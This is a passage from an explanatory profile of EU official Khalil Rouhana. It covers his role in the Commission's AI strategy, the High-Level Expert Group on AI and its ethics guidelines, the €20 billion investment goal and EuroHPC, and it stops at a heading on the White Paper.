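# Khalil Rouhana on EU AI strategy and the making of the AI Act

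## Who is Khalil Rouhana, and what was his job at the European Commission?

Khalil Rouhana is a French engineer who joined the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, in 1992. In December 2016 he became Deputy Director-General of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, which funds digital research and drafts digital law. A Deputy Director-General is a senior civil servant who oversees several directorates and reports to the department's Director-General. Rouhana's responsibilities included artificial intelligence when the Commission wrote its first AI strategy, took advice from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, and began work on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

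Newspapers seldom mention Rouhana, which is normal for an official of his rank. Commissioners announce policy and answer for it in public. The officials who choose which robotics projects get money, or who write the first draft of a law, mostly work two or three levels below them, where Rouhana spent his Commission career. AI policy in Brussels grew largely out of research funding and industrial policy, with regulation coming later, and his posts followed much the same path.

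### From aeronautics to the research programmes

The fullest account of his education and early career is Europeana's *Khalil Rouhana*, a short speaker profile from the organisation that runs Europe's digital library. He took a master's degree in electrical and electronic engineering at the École Supérieure d'Électricité (Supélec), a French engineering school. He began as a research and development engineer in the aeronautics industry, worked for the French university in Beirut, and set up his own engineering company. Then, for the five years before he came to Brussels, he directed an institute and school of engineering in France, one of the *grandes écoles*, which are selective colleges separate from the ordinary universities. The profile does not name the company or the school. ARTEMIS-IA's *Khalil Rouhana*, an earlier biography published by an industry association for embedded computing,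 lists two master's degrees instead of one.

Rouhana started at the Commission as a project officer in ESPRIT, the EU's research programme for information technology in the 1980s and 1990s. Project officers run calls for proposals, arrange for outside experts to judge the bids, and follow the winning teams until their funding ends. He worked on high-performance computing and "Future and Emerging Technologies", the budget line for high-risk research. This work was only indirectly connected with AI at the time, but the connection became closer once large models needed supercomputers for training. EuroHPC, the EU's later joint undertaking for buying supercomputers, belongs to the same line of policy.

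Rouhana's first management job came in 2002, as deputy head of the unit for research and innovation strategy in information and communication technology (ICT), and two years later he became its head. Parlementaire Monitor's *European Commission appoints new Deputy Directors-General to three of its departments* (2016), a reprint of the Commission's notice, gives these dates. Strategy units work on how to divide the research budget among fields rather than on individual projects, so he had moved from managing grants to debating priorities.

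In 2011 he became Director for Digital Content and Cognitive Systems in the Commission's Information Society department, the forerunner of DG CONNECT. "Cognitive systems" was the Commission's term in those years for AI research, much of it in robotics, on machines that perceive, learn and act in surroundings not fully described to them in advance. The European Commission's *Connect organisation chart* (2012), a draft dated 17 April, already lists him in a different post, as head of Directorate A, Components and Systems.

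That directorate had five units, covering photonics, robotics, components, "complex systems and advanced computing", and administration and finance. Thomas Skordas headed the photonics unit. According to the ARTEMIS-IA biography, Rouhana was responsible for industrial development as well as research, and his directorate was the department's lead for the part of Horizon 2020, the EU research programme of 2014 to 2020, on industrial technologies.

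His last post as a director, for Digital Industry, brought him closest to the later AI debate. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists "robotics and AI" among the technologies his directorate funded, along with microelectronics, photonics and embedded software. The directorate also coordinated the EU strategy for getting companies in every sector to use digital technology. It followed the effects of digitisation on work in industry, as well as legal questions such as the "liability and safety of autonomous systems". Rouhana's job therefore included following the question of who is liable for damage caused by autonomous machines before the end of 2016, well before the Commission proposed any AI law. There is no sign, though, that his directorate was drafting rules on these issues.

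The European Commission (2016) announced his promotion on 22 November 2016. The notice gave no starting date for him, but Europeana gives it as 1 December 2016. According to the notice, he would be in charge of the department's "overall strategic orientation and management", with particular attention to the research programmes, digital industry, and the move of government and public services to digital technology. The notice does not mention AI, but the later Europeana profile mentions it alongside cybersecurity.

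Rouhana had been funding AI and robotics research for years, so that gap is less significant than it may seem. In 2016 the Commission could treat AI as one item under "digital industry". Over the following years AI became a policy field with its own name, and it went to Rouhana, the deputy who already had the research money and the industrial contacts.

### How the Commission makes policy

Commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission politically. They decide collectively and serve five-year terms. Below them are the administrative departments, called Directorates-General, which numbered more than thirty in 2015. Covington's *Reshuffle of Directors-General at European Commission* (2015), a law firm's note on that year's senior appointments, calls the Directors-General who run these departments "technocratic heads". Commissioners help choose them. In the 2015 round, each commissioner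 named three senior managers they would like as Director-General, and the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, then consulted the vice-presidents concerned.

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The department in charge consults the public and interested parties, studies the likely effects of several options, and writes a draft. Other departments and the Commission's lawyers comment on it, and the commissioners then adopt the text as the Commission's proposal. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each can amend it, and it becomes law only when both accept the same wording. Commission officials attend the negotiations and defend or adjust their text, but they have no vote.

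Officials have more freedom over spending. Parliament and Council adopt the regulation that creates a funding programme and sets its budget. The Commission then writes the work programmes, which set out what kinds of project may apply and how much money each topic gets, and national representatives examine them in committee. A director who knows the field well can shape a research area for years this way without politicians taking much notice. Strategies, white papers and other non-binding policy documents need only the commissioners' approval. Much of the Commission's output on AI between 2018 and 2020 consisted of such documents.

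DG CONNECT is a large department. Its 2012 organisation chart shows a Director-General, two deputies, nine directorates and more than forty units, covering subjects from radio spectrum to health. *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, the department's current web page, describes its work as supporting, funding and regulating digital technology and enforcing EU rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI. Most of that enforcement work is newer than Rouhana's time as deputy, when the department mainly funded digital technology and drafted rules for it.

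### Between Viola and Sioli

Rouhana's superior was Roberto Viola, the Director-General, who had spent years writing and applying rules for the telecoms industry. According to the European Commission's *Roberto Viola* (2025), Viola was secretary general of AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, from 2005 to 2012, chaired the group of European telecoms regulators in 2007, and was himself a deputy at DG CONNECT from 2012 to 2015. Rouhana had instead spent years giving researchers and companies money to build things.

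Lucilla Sioli, an economist and Commission civil servant since 1997, ranked below Rouhana. OECD's *Lucilla Sioli* gives her title as Director for "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry", responsible for policy development on AI and semiconductors. Her directorate looks very much like the one Rouhana had left. Both coordinated the strategy for digitising European industry and funded research in microelectronics, photonics, robotics and AI. The main difference is that the title now included AI.

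On AI, Sioli, whose staff developed the policy, therefore probably reported to Rouhana, who reported to Viola. This is a fairly safe inference from their job descriptions. DG CONNECT had more than one deputy director-general, and the Commission's notice *Commission strengthens top management* gives 1 January 2016 as the date Claire Bury took up such a post there. The deputies divide the department by directorate, as the title of one such job in the EU Whoiswho staff directory shows, *Deputy Director-General in charge of Directorates B, D, F, G & I*. Since AI was among Rouhana's duties, he presumably oversaw Sioli's directorate.

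Within that share of the department, a deputy can settle priorities between directorates, send a draft back for more work, and choose which problems to take to the Director-General. He also speaks for the department to expert groups, national officials and companies, and hears their complaints before the commissioner does. But he cannot propose a law, commit the Commission to a position, or set the size of a budget. A Director-General can overrule him, and in practice so can a commissioner's private office.

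The rank of Deputy Director-General was not rare. Parlementaire Monitor's *Senior management shuffle in Commission* counts 36 Deputy Directors-General across the Commission in 2015, slightly more than the 33 Directors-General.

The Commission also wants different things from different deputies. It gave Renate Nikolay a deputy's post at DG CONNECT in October 2022. The Commission's announcement, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2022), praised her ability to lead "the preparation of major regulatory initiatives" and to negotiate them between the institutions. The notice of Rouhana's appointment six years earlier had focused on research programmes and industry. His background suited the investment side of AI policy better than the regulatory side, although he was responsible for both.

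### When did he leave?

No available source says when or why Rouhana left the post, or what he did next. The best clue to when he left is the career of Thomas Skordas, the former head of photonics in his directorate. A profile from Falling Walls, a science foundation in Berlin, lists Skordas as acting Deputy Director-General of DG CONNECT from April 2021 and as Deputy Director-General from May 2022. *Thomas Skordas*, from the Greek conference organiser Delphi Economic Forum, confirms the May 2022 date, but neither source mentions Rouhana.

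An acting appointment usually fills an empty post, but it can also cover for somebody who is away. DG CONNECT also had more than one deputy, so Skordas could have been standing in for someone other than Rouhana. Rouhana is the more likely predecessor because he was responsible for research, and Skordas had worked on EU computing research since the 1990s and from March 2017 directed the department's work on "Digital Excellence and Science Infrastructure". Rouhana had probably left by April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. If so, he had no official part in the three years of negotiation that followed.

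Retirement is a plausible reason, though this is a guess. By 1992 Rouhana had already been an aeronautics engineer, founded a company and run an engineering school, so he would have been nearing the end of a normal career in 2021.

The Commission's published information on jobs after public service does not show what Rouhana did after he left. Officials who want to take up work within two years of leaving must tell the institution, and for the first twelve months former senior managers are in principle barred from lobbying their old colleagues on matters they handled in their last three years. The Commission publishes some of the resulting decisions each year. Its *Communication to the Commission on the publication of information concerning occupational activities* (2022) covers decisions from 2021, when 18 former senior managers declared 30 activities. It names only four of them, and Rouhana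 is not one of the four. The list includes only work that might involve lobbying within the first year, so his name would also be missing if he had taken a teaching post, waited until 2022 to take a job, or stopped working.

### Whose views does an official express?

Two of the four people on that list, Klaus-Dieter Borchardt and Artur Runge-Metzger, had to make clear in their new roles that they were acting in a personal capacity and did not represent the European Commission. One had moved to an energy research institute, the other to an environmental group and a university institute. The Commission evidently expected listeners to assume that they still spoke for it, even after they had left. That assumption is even stronger for a serving deputy such as Rouhana. EU staff rules give officials freedom of expression but also require loyalty and impartiality, and an official who opens a conference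 under his job title is there to present the Commission's policy.

Most of what Rouhana said in public about AI is therefore mainly evidence of the Commission's position. A remark that repeats a document the Commission had already published reveals almost nothing about his own views. His remarks reveal more when he spoke before the Commission had settled its position, answered a question without a prepared text, or kept returning to one part of a policy without discussing the rest. Even then, it is hard to tell his preferences from his department's.

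The record is thin, which makes this harder. All Commission managers must now publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists and other interest representatives, but in Rouhana's time that kind of disclosure did not extend below Directors-General to their deputies. What remains is mostly paraphrase by note-takers at expert meetings and public events, who had their own reasons for what they recorded and left out.

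## What did he ask of the High-Level Expert Group on AI?

Rouhana opened the first meeting of the High-Level Expert Group on AI in Brussels on 27 June 2018. According to a paraphrase of his remarks, he asked the group to help close Europe's investment gap with the US and Asia, prepare workers for AI, and write an ethical framework that protects fundamental rights. These requests came from a strategy the Commission had published two months earlier.

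### Choosing the members

The Commission advertised for members of the expert group on 9 March 2018. The European Commission's *Call for applications* (2018) provided for up to 30 members, whose advice would not be binding. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and chose 52 members, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). On 14 June, the day of that announcement, it also launched the European AI Alliance, an open forum with an online platform where anyone could comment on the group's work.

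Under the call for applications, the members were to be appointed by the Director-General of DG CONNECT, who was Viola, not Rouhana. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the slides for the group's October meeting, instead credits the appointments to Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for digital policy, and Vice-President Andrus Ansip. Paper applications went to the department's robotics and AI unit, so Rouhana's staff probably did much of the work of sifting the candidates. There is no evidence of how far he took part in the selection himself.

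DG CONNECT also convened the meetings and picked the heads of the two working groups, under the European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The members wrote the texts and adopted them by consensus if possible, and otherwise by majority vote.

### The first meeting

Forty-four of the group's 52 members attended its first meeting, along with twenty Commission officials, half of them from DG CONNECT. The agenda, the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018), lists Rouhana as chair of the opening session, from 9:00 to 10:50. The European Commission's *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), dated three weeks later, records what he said. Before Rouhana spoke, Carl-Christian Buhr, from Gabriel's private office, told members there was "no time to lose".

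Rouhana then explained the mandate and what the Commission expected. According to the note-taker's summary, he said Europe was strong in AI research, industry and services but was behind the US and Asia in stepping up investment and had to correct this. He said Europe should shape AI to its own purposes and values and become a competitive place to invest. He added that the member states had committed to a common approach.

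He divided the strategy into three "pillars": building up technology, industrial capacity and the use of AI; preparing for the social and economic changes AI would bring; and making sure Europe had a suitable ethical and legal framework.

He was most specific about investment. The goal was to raise combined public and private funding to €20 billion a year after 2020. The Commission would support AI centres of excellence, extend the network of Digital Innovation Hubs, which help local companies adopt digital technology, and set up platforms offering AI tools and data on demand. According to the minutes, he expected the Commission's public investment to draw in "significant public investment", though "public" in that phrase may be a slip for "private".

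He spoke of developing talent and keeping it in Europe, anticipating how AI would change different sectors, and retraining the workforce. He also wanted the group's documents to protect fundamental rights and European values. The ethical framework should give citizens fair access and fair treatment, so that "AI is not for the Elite, it is for Everyone". The minutes put no other words of his in quotation marks, and even these could come from a slide.

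According to the minutes, he did not say which uses of AI the law should restrict, or whether Europe needed a new law. He was more specific about investment, with a sum and a list of things to fund. This fits Commission policy in mid-2018, when the spending plans were further along than the rules.

Rouhana closed the session by announcing that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman and former Nokia executive, would chair the group. Under the call for applications, DG CONNECT was to appoint the chair on the group's recommendation. The minutes mention no recommendation, though members may have made one beforehand.

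From that point "the Chair" in the minutes means Ala-Pietilä, whose remarks are easy to misattribute to Rouhana. Ala-Pietilä ended the day by urging members to move quickly and use their own networks. Rouhana appears only once more, asking for volunteers to head the working groups on ethics and on policy and investment. Two members, Nozha Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan, took those jobs.

### Answers from "the Commission"

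Members also asked questions during the opening session, and the minutes attribute all eleven recorded replies to "the Commission". Some of these replies are more interesting than Rouhana's prepared remarks.

When asked what counted as AI, the Commission told members not to spend all their time on the question. It suggested a broad definition and described AI as "the bringing of autonomy into artefacts". One participant wanted a legal framework developed alongside the ethical one to protect consumers. The Commission agreed that putting the guidelines into practice would have to cover legal protections. It also said policy was needed on "sandboxes", controlled settings for deploying and testing AI. It responded to a comment about global competition by saying that "AI cannot be imposed on us".

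Rouhana chaired the meeting, so he may well have given several of these answers. But Lucilla Sioli, the director for AI, and her colleague Nathalie Smuha had just given presentations, and other officials were in the room. The exchange on legal protections would be useful early evidence that Rouhana favoured binding rules if the minutes named him as the speaker, but they don't say who spoke.

No minutes of a later meeting that mention him have turned up. Sioli gave the Commission's welcome at the group's workshops in September and December 2018, according to the European Commission's *First Workshop* (2018) and *AI HLEG Workshop* (2018), and she wrote the department's blog post about the first. Members sent their drafts to Smuha. The slides for the October meeting in Helsinki do not name Rouhana. He seems to have left regular contact with the group to Sioli and her staff.

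### What the group delivered

The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), "Trustworthy AI" has to be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The guidelines turn this into seven requirements:

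- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* explains that the last chapter of the guidelines is a checklist for assessing a system against the requirements, meant mainly for developers and organisations that deploy AI.

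The guidelines are close to what Rouhana had requested on ethics. They start from fundamental rights, and their fairness requirement covers both the access and the treatment he had mentioned. But they were voluntary, so the legal part of that pillar was still unsettled.

The group's second document followed on 26 June 2019. The European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* counts 33 recommendations, mostly addressed to EU institutions and member states. *An EU Approach to AI*, Ní Cheallacháin's analysis for an Irish think tank, found that they reflected and expanded on the three parts of the Commission's strategy. Ala-Pietilä's summary, recorded in the consultancy Aphaia's *First European AI Alliance Assembly overview*, included stronger research, better education, a single European market for Trustworthy AI and an attractive climate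 for investors. It also included a "risk-based governance approach", which goes further than anything the minutes attribute to Rouhana.

Members were less keen to work on his aim of AI for everyone. By October 2018 the group had sub-groups on AI in public services and on engaging citizens, but according to the slides for the Helsinki meeting, there was "only low interest" among members in joining either. The organisers proposed renaming the citizens' sub-group.

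The overlap between his requests and the results is weak evidence of his influence, because the Commission had decided on the two documents and their subjects before he spoke, and his pillars were already its published policy. After the recommendations appeared, the Commission extended the group's mandate by a year. Its summary of the work lists two further products, a revised self-assessment checklist and a paper applying the recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. The mandate ended in July 2020.

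### Red lines and "ethics washing"

The group's best-known quarrel was over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining them. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta list some of their candidates: research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

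None survived as a prohibition in the guidelines. Metzinger told EUobserver (*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, 2022) that industry members had threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the document. According to the same article, Ala-Pietilä instructed him to remove it. The final text refers instead to "critical concerns". DataEthics' *A human centric approach to AI*, an account from inside the group, says these are described in very general terms.

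In March 2019, before the guidelines came out, Metzinger (2019) publicly called them "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a European Parliament event. In an April op-ed, he described them as a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best text in the world on the subject, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. His term "ethics washing" means holding an ethics debate to delay or prevent legislation.

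Metzinger had a point about the numbers. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives among the 52 members, including lobby associations, and only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that the software company SAP in effect had three representatives: an employee, the trade association Digitaleurope, and Ala-Pietilä, who sat on its supervisory board. The Commission's figures are similar. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) gives the final membership as 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies.

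Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the digital market, replied that the group's work went well beyond ethics and needed companies of different sizes and sectors. Digitaleurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, whom Pachl blamed for the removal of the red lines, told EUobserver that the group was "very diverse". Thiébaut Weber, the trade union member, called the selection undemocratic. Breton's explanation accounts for the number of companies better than for the small number of civil society groups, especially since the Commission had first planned to include more civil society groups and fewer companies, according to internal documents EUobserver found.

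Academics as well as industry pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had also drafted a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed, and only a footnote remained. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with some unsuccessful drafting, shared his disappointment.

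Some of the red lines came back two months later in a softer form. In its June recommendations, which were only advice, the group spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. Pachl thought the part on regulation "rather watered-down". Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, said in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations did too little to enforce human rights.

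Neither Klöver and Fanta nor EUobserver mentions Rouhana, and no complaint about him has surfaced. His department chose the members and he announced the chair who later told Metzinger to drop the wording, so he shares some responsibility for how the Commission set up the group. It is unknown whether he had a view on red lines or followed the argument.

### The AI Alliance Assembly

The group presented its recommendations in Brussels on 26 June 2019, at the first European AI Alliance Assembly, which about 500 Alliance members attended. Gabriel opened the assembly and repeated the goal of €20 billion a year, according to *The Ethics Guidelines*, a note from FERMA, a federation of risk managers.

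The European Commission's programme lists Rouhana twice, first on an afternoon panel on international governance with speakers from the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the OECD and the expert group, and later giving the "wrap-up and conclusions". The programme shows only what the organisers planned, and there is no written record of what he said. Aphaia quotes three other panellists. Raja Chatila, from the expert group, warned against immediately demanding that every machine learning system be explainable, while Moez Chakchouk of UNESCO called for more education and Dirk Pilat of the OECD for shared practices.

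According to Aphaia's report, the day closed with someone reviewing the four afternoon workshops and then reflecting on the need to bring AI regulation closer to the reality of businesses and society. The programme gave that slot to Rouhana, so the remark may be his, but Aphaia names no speaker. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that attended, mentions video recordings of the event, which could show who spoke.

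## How did he want Europe to invest in AI?

Rouhana presented a strategy in which the EU would spend a fairly small amount of its own money on AI to attract much more from national governments and companies. In June 2018 he gave the expert group a goal of €20 billion a year after 2020 from all these sources combined. About a twentieth of that was to come from the EU budget.

*The EU's role in Artificial Intelligence*, by Ratso, another Commission official, listed the same instruments and goal. It put existing investment at €4 billion to €5 billion a year, so meeting the goal meant at least quadrupling it.

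### Whose €20 billion?

The European Commission's minutes of the June meeting give the sum without explaining who would pay. The Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which followed in December, splits it between the public sector and private investment. Member states and the Commission would together provide about €7 billion a year, and companies and investors the remaining €13 billion or so. The Commission proposed to contribute at least €1 billion a year from two programmes starting in 2021: Horizon Europe, for research, and the Digital Europe Programme, for putting digital technology to use.

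Europe lagged well behind North America and Asia in private AI investment. The Commission cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that such investment in 2016 came to between €2.4 billion and €3.2 billion in Europe, against at least €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia.

The deadline was vague. Rouhana spoke of "beyond 2020", while under the December plan investment would rise gradually to €20 billion a year over the following decade. When Commissioner Gabriel repeated the goal in June 2019, she applied it to every year from 2021 to 2027, "using" the two EU programmes, according to FERMA. That would have totalled €140 billion, more than the programmes' combined budgets, so she must have meant that EU money would help attract the rest.

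Public money was supposed to attract private investment mainly through partnerships with industry. The Commission funds research on an agenda agreed with companies, which commit to investing alongside it. The robotics and big data partnerships of 2014 to 2020 combined €1.2 billion of public money with €3.2 billion from industry. The Commission raised its AI research spending to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020 and expected this to trigger another €2.5 billion from existing partnerships, according to Silicon UK's *EU Calls For €20bn Artificial Intelligence Cash Injection*. The Commission also thought companies would invest more if they could sell across Europe under one set of rules.

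The trouble with this argument is that nobody knows how much of the €3.2 billion the companies would have spent anyway.

Two of the instruments Rouhana named in June 2018 were fairly cheap. For the centres of excellence, the Commission spent €50 million over four years on networks such as ELISE and AI4Media, which linked existing AI laboratories. The other was the "AI-on-demand" platform, a shared online collection of algorithms, data and software that the AI4EU project began building in 2019. The third instrument, a network of Digital Innovation Hubs, became a much larger programme.

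### What did the member states agree to?

Officials from the member states, Norway, Switzerland and the Commission worked out the details of the Coordinated Plan between June and November 2018. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018, annex) "encouraged" all member states to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019 that set out how much they would invest. Each government could decide the form and contents of its strategy. Governments were also to choose innovation hubs specialising in AI, agree on common indicators with the Commission, and review progress every year.

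None of this was legally binding. Member states accepted that national spending had to rise, but the plan gave no country a share of the €7 billion. Even the Commission's figures for the years after 2020 depended on budgets that Parliament and the Council had yet to adopt.

No statement by Rouhana about the plan has turned up. The group of national officials who negotiated it was named partly after "Digitising European Industry", the strategy his old directorate had coordinated, but there is no record of what he did in the negotiations.

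The European Commission published its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* on 21 April 2021, the day it proposed the AI Act. Rouhana had probably already left by then. According to the review, 19 member states had national strategies, which varied widely. Germany had raised its commitment from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025, while some other strategies were broad political documents covering many separate initiatives.

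The review kept the €20 billion goal. Its slogan was "accelerate, act and align". The main changes were a timetable of specific actions and more attention to particular sectors, including health, farming and law enforcement. The EU's new pandemic recovery fund also offered member states €672.5 billion in loans and grants, of which up to €134 billion was meant for digital projects of all kinds. The Commission urged governments to spend some of this on AI, but again it could not require them to.

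### The Digital Europe Programme

Rouhana spoke about the Digital Europe Programme in a keynote at EFECS 2019, an electronics industry conference. *Foundations for trust* (2020), a summary of the speech by the industry association ARTEMIS, quotes him directly in only one passage, where he defines digital sovereignty as "the minimum autonomy to shape our fate" and says Europe needs it. He also wanted to get the technology to businesses and citizens, improve skills, and use digital tools to make the economy greener.

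The rest of the summary is paraphrase, and it is sometimes hard to tell Rouhana's views from those of the association, ARTEMIS. According to the summary, the proposed €9.2 billion programme would boost investment in supercomputing, AI, cybersecurity and digital skills. The summary ends with a call to double digital investment in the EU budget. That call may have been Rouhana's own, or it may have come from ARTEMIS, whose members stood to gain from it.

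The speech apparently used ECSEL, the EU's electronics partnership with governments and companies, to show that joint funding worked. In its first five years ECSEL funded projects worth €3.37 billion, of which the EU paid €822 million, so each euro from the EU came with about three from elsewhere. The summary also credits ECSEL with a recovery in the revenue of Europe's big chip companies, from about $17 billion to some $27 billion. This is less convincing because, according to the same text, Europe's share of world component production had not grown, so European companies may simply have benefited from a growing market.

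Digital Europe's final budget was smaller than proposed. FFG's *Digital Europe Programme* (2025), a presentation by Austria's research funding agency, puts it at €8.1 billion for 2021 to 2027. That includes €2 billion for supercomputing and €1.66 billion for AI, an average of less than €240 million a year for AI.

Digital Europe mostly pays for putting existing technology into service, and its partners usually have to cover at least half the cost. One of its better-known uses was helping to deploy and maintain the EU's COVID certificates, which had little to do with AI. Millions of people used the certificates to travel.

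### Test sites and innovation hubs

A testing and experimentation facility is a site with equipment and specialist staff where developers can try out an AI product in real or nearly real conditions before selling it. In 2018 the Commission proposed spending up to €1.5 billion from Digital Europe on several of these sites. By the 2021 review it was planning first calls for manufacturing, health, farming and food, smart communities, and "edge AI", with roughly €20 million to €75 million for each. The five together would get at most about €375 million. The Commission asked member states to match the funding.

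The edge AI facility is for chips that run AI on the device itself, such as a car or a sensor, instead of sending data to a distant computer. The testing equipment is expensive, so companies of any size were to share it.

The hubs are for companies that want to use AI rather than develop it. Before buying a camera system, a small manufacturer could use a hub to find out whether it would detect faulty parts, get advice on financing it, and train its staff. The hubs already existed under the previous research programme, but the EU's auditors had asked for better funding and monitoring. Under Digital Europe, the Commission relaunched them as European Digital Innovation Hubs, with €1.5 billion from the EU and member states for a network of about 200.

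In October 2025 the Commission renewed funding, worth €342 million, for 83 of the hubs to turn them into "Experience Centres for AI", according to Adhimi's *EU funds 83 Digital Hubs with €342M to boost AI innovation*. HaDEA's *Shaping the AI frontier* (2026), a report from the EU agency that organised that June's hub summit, describes the task as getting small firms and public administrations to use existing AI infrastructure. Rouhana had made much the same point about hubs and platforms eight years earlier.

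### From supercomputers to gigafactories

The EU set up EuroHPC in 2018 to share the cost of supercomputers that few countries could afford alone. Users across Europe can apply for time on them. In September 2020, while Rouhana was still deputy, the Commission proposed a new regulation that would allow €8 billion of investment. ETP4HPC's *Commission sets out new ambitious mission to lead on supercomputing* quotes only Commissioner Breton on the proposal.

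*The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) reports that 36 states now take part in the undertaking, along with the Commission and three private members. The EU contributes about €3.1 billion, nearly two thirds of it from Digital Europe.

According to the summary of Rouhana's 2019 speech, the EU's ten fastest supercomputers would go from about 25 petaflops in 2018 to almost 150 in 2020, "ahead of the US and China". A petaflop is a thousand million million calculations a second. The comparison with the US looks wrong, since a single American machine, Summit, was already running at nearly 150 petaflops.

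Europe later caught up to some extent. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany that opened in September 2025, is the first in Europe to reach a thousand petaflops, or "exascale", according to the European Commission. An evaluation circulated by the Council of the EU found that EuroHPC had succeeded in getting the Commission and member states to invest together. This is probably the best evidence for the approach Rouhana described, at least where governments are buying one expensive thing they all need.

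Later policy built on EuroHPC, but no source links Rouhana to that policy. In June 2024 the Council amended the EuroHPC regulation so that EuroHPC could acquire and run "AI factories", supercomputing centres with services for companies developing AI. The Commission and member states planned to invest €2.1 billion in them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Event Highlights* reports that a Commission official counted nineteen AI factories.

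The most advanced AI factories would have up to 25,000 AI processors, enough only for mid-range models, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2025). The Commission therefore proposed much larger "gigafactories", and a further amendment in 2026 added them to EuroHPC's work.

### Did the money arrive?

Europe reached its first investment target, a total of €20 billion for 2018 to 2020, according to Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments*. But Rouhana had told the expert group that the aim was to close the gap with global competitors. The gap with the United States more than doubled over the same period, to over €10 billion, according to estimates cited by the European Court of Auditors in its May 2024 report.

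The auditors thought the 2018 and 2021 plans were comprehensive and broadly in line with good practice elsewhere, but they were much more critical of how the Commission had carried them out. Coordination with the member states had produced only "limited effects", partly because nobody had settled how much each country would contribute. The Commission had no proper system for tracking the results of AI investment, and the test sites and the on-demand platform had been slow to start.

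The most damaging finding for the strategy Rouhana presented was that the Commission had spent more on AI research without significantly increasing the amount companies put into the projects. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) argued that it normally pays the full cost of early-stage research, so most of the private investment would appear elsewhere. It expected the new AI partnership to attract money at a rate similar to earlier partnerships. That is possible, but the Commission did not yet have the figures to show it.

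Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the Commission nearly reached its €1.5 billion target for 2018 to 2020, then fell €600 million short of a planned €2 billion in the next two years because Horizon Europe started late. The auditors also found that the EU had funded three separate, uncoordinated projects to classify types of AI. One cybersecurity project's plan for exploiting its results grew from eight pages to 117, but the project did not commercialise any results.

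The Commission disputes the shortfall, saying it made more than €3 billion available for AI in 2021 and 2022. The two figures probably measure different things, since the Commission's covers calls for proposals and is based on a system that identifies AI in every part of Horizon Europe.

The Commission conceded that the 2018 target "can no longer serve as a benchmark" after the boom in generative AI, and agreed to work out a new one. But it rejected national investment targets, arguing that countries would all invest in the same popular areas. It also refused to set AI-specific performance targets because of the extra paperwork. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments that would have to help supply the data, agreed with the auditors that measurable performance targets were needed, provided they did not add to the burden.

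Rouhana is partly responsible for these weaknesses, because he was the deputy in charge of AI when the Commission drew up the 2018 plan without national shares or a working monitoring system. He had probably left before most of the delays in starting Horizon Europe and opening the test sites.

Europe was still well behind in 2023, when venture capital funding for AI was €8 billion in the EU, €18 billion in China and €55 billion in the United States, according to OECD figures cited by Science|Business. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, with €50 billion from the EU and the rest from companies and investors, as Fortune (2025) reported. The sums are much larger than in 2018, but most of the money is again supposed to come from private sources.

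Businesses are adopting AI faster than before. About 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The EU's target is 75% by 2030, which would take an average rise of 11 percentage points a year.

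## What did he say about regulating AI, and what became of it in the AI Act?

Only one statement by Rouhana relevant to AI regulation has turned up from the years after his 2018 remarks to the expert group. It is his closing address to the second European AI Alliance Assembly on 9 October 2020, which survives as a one-paragraph summary. According to the summary, he wanted Europe to promote innovation while making sure that AI upheld European values, but it gives no position on any particular rule. The Commission had published its White Paper on AI that February, and it proposed the AI Act six months after he spoke.

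### The White Paper

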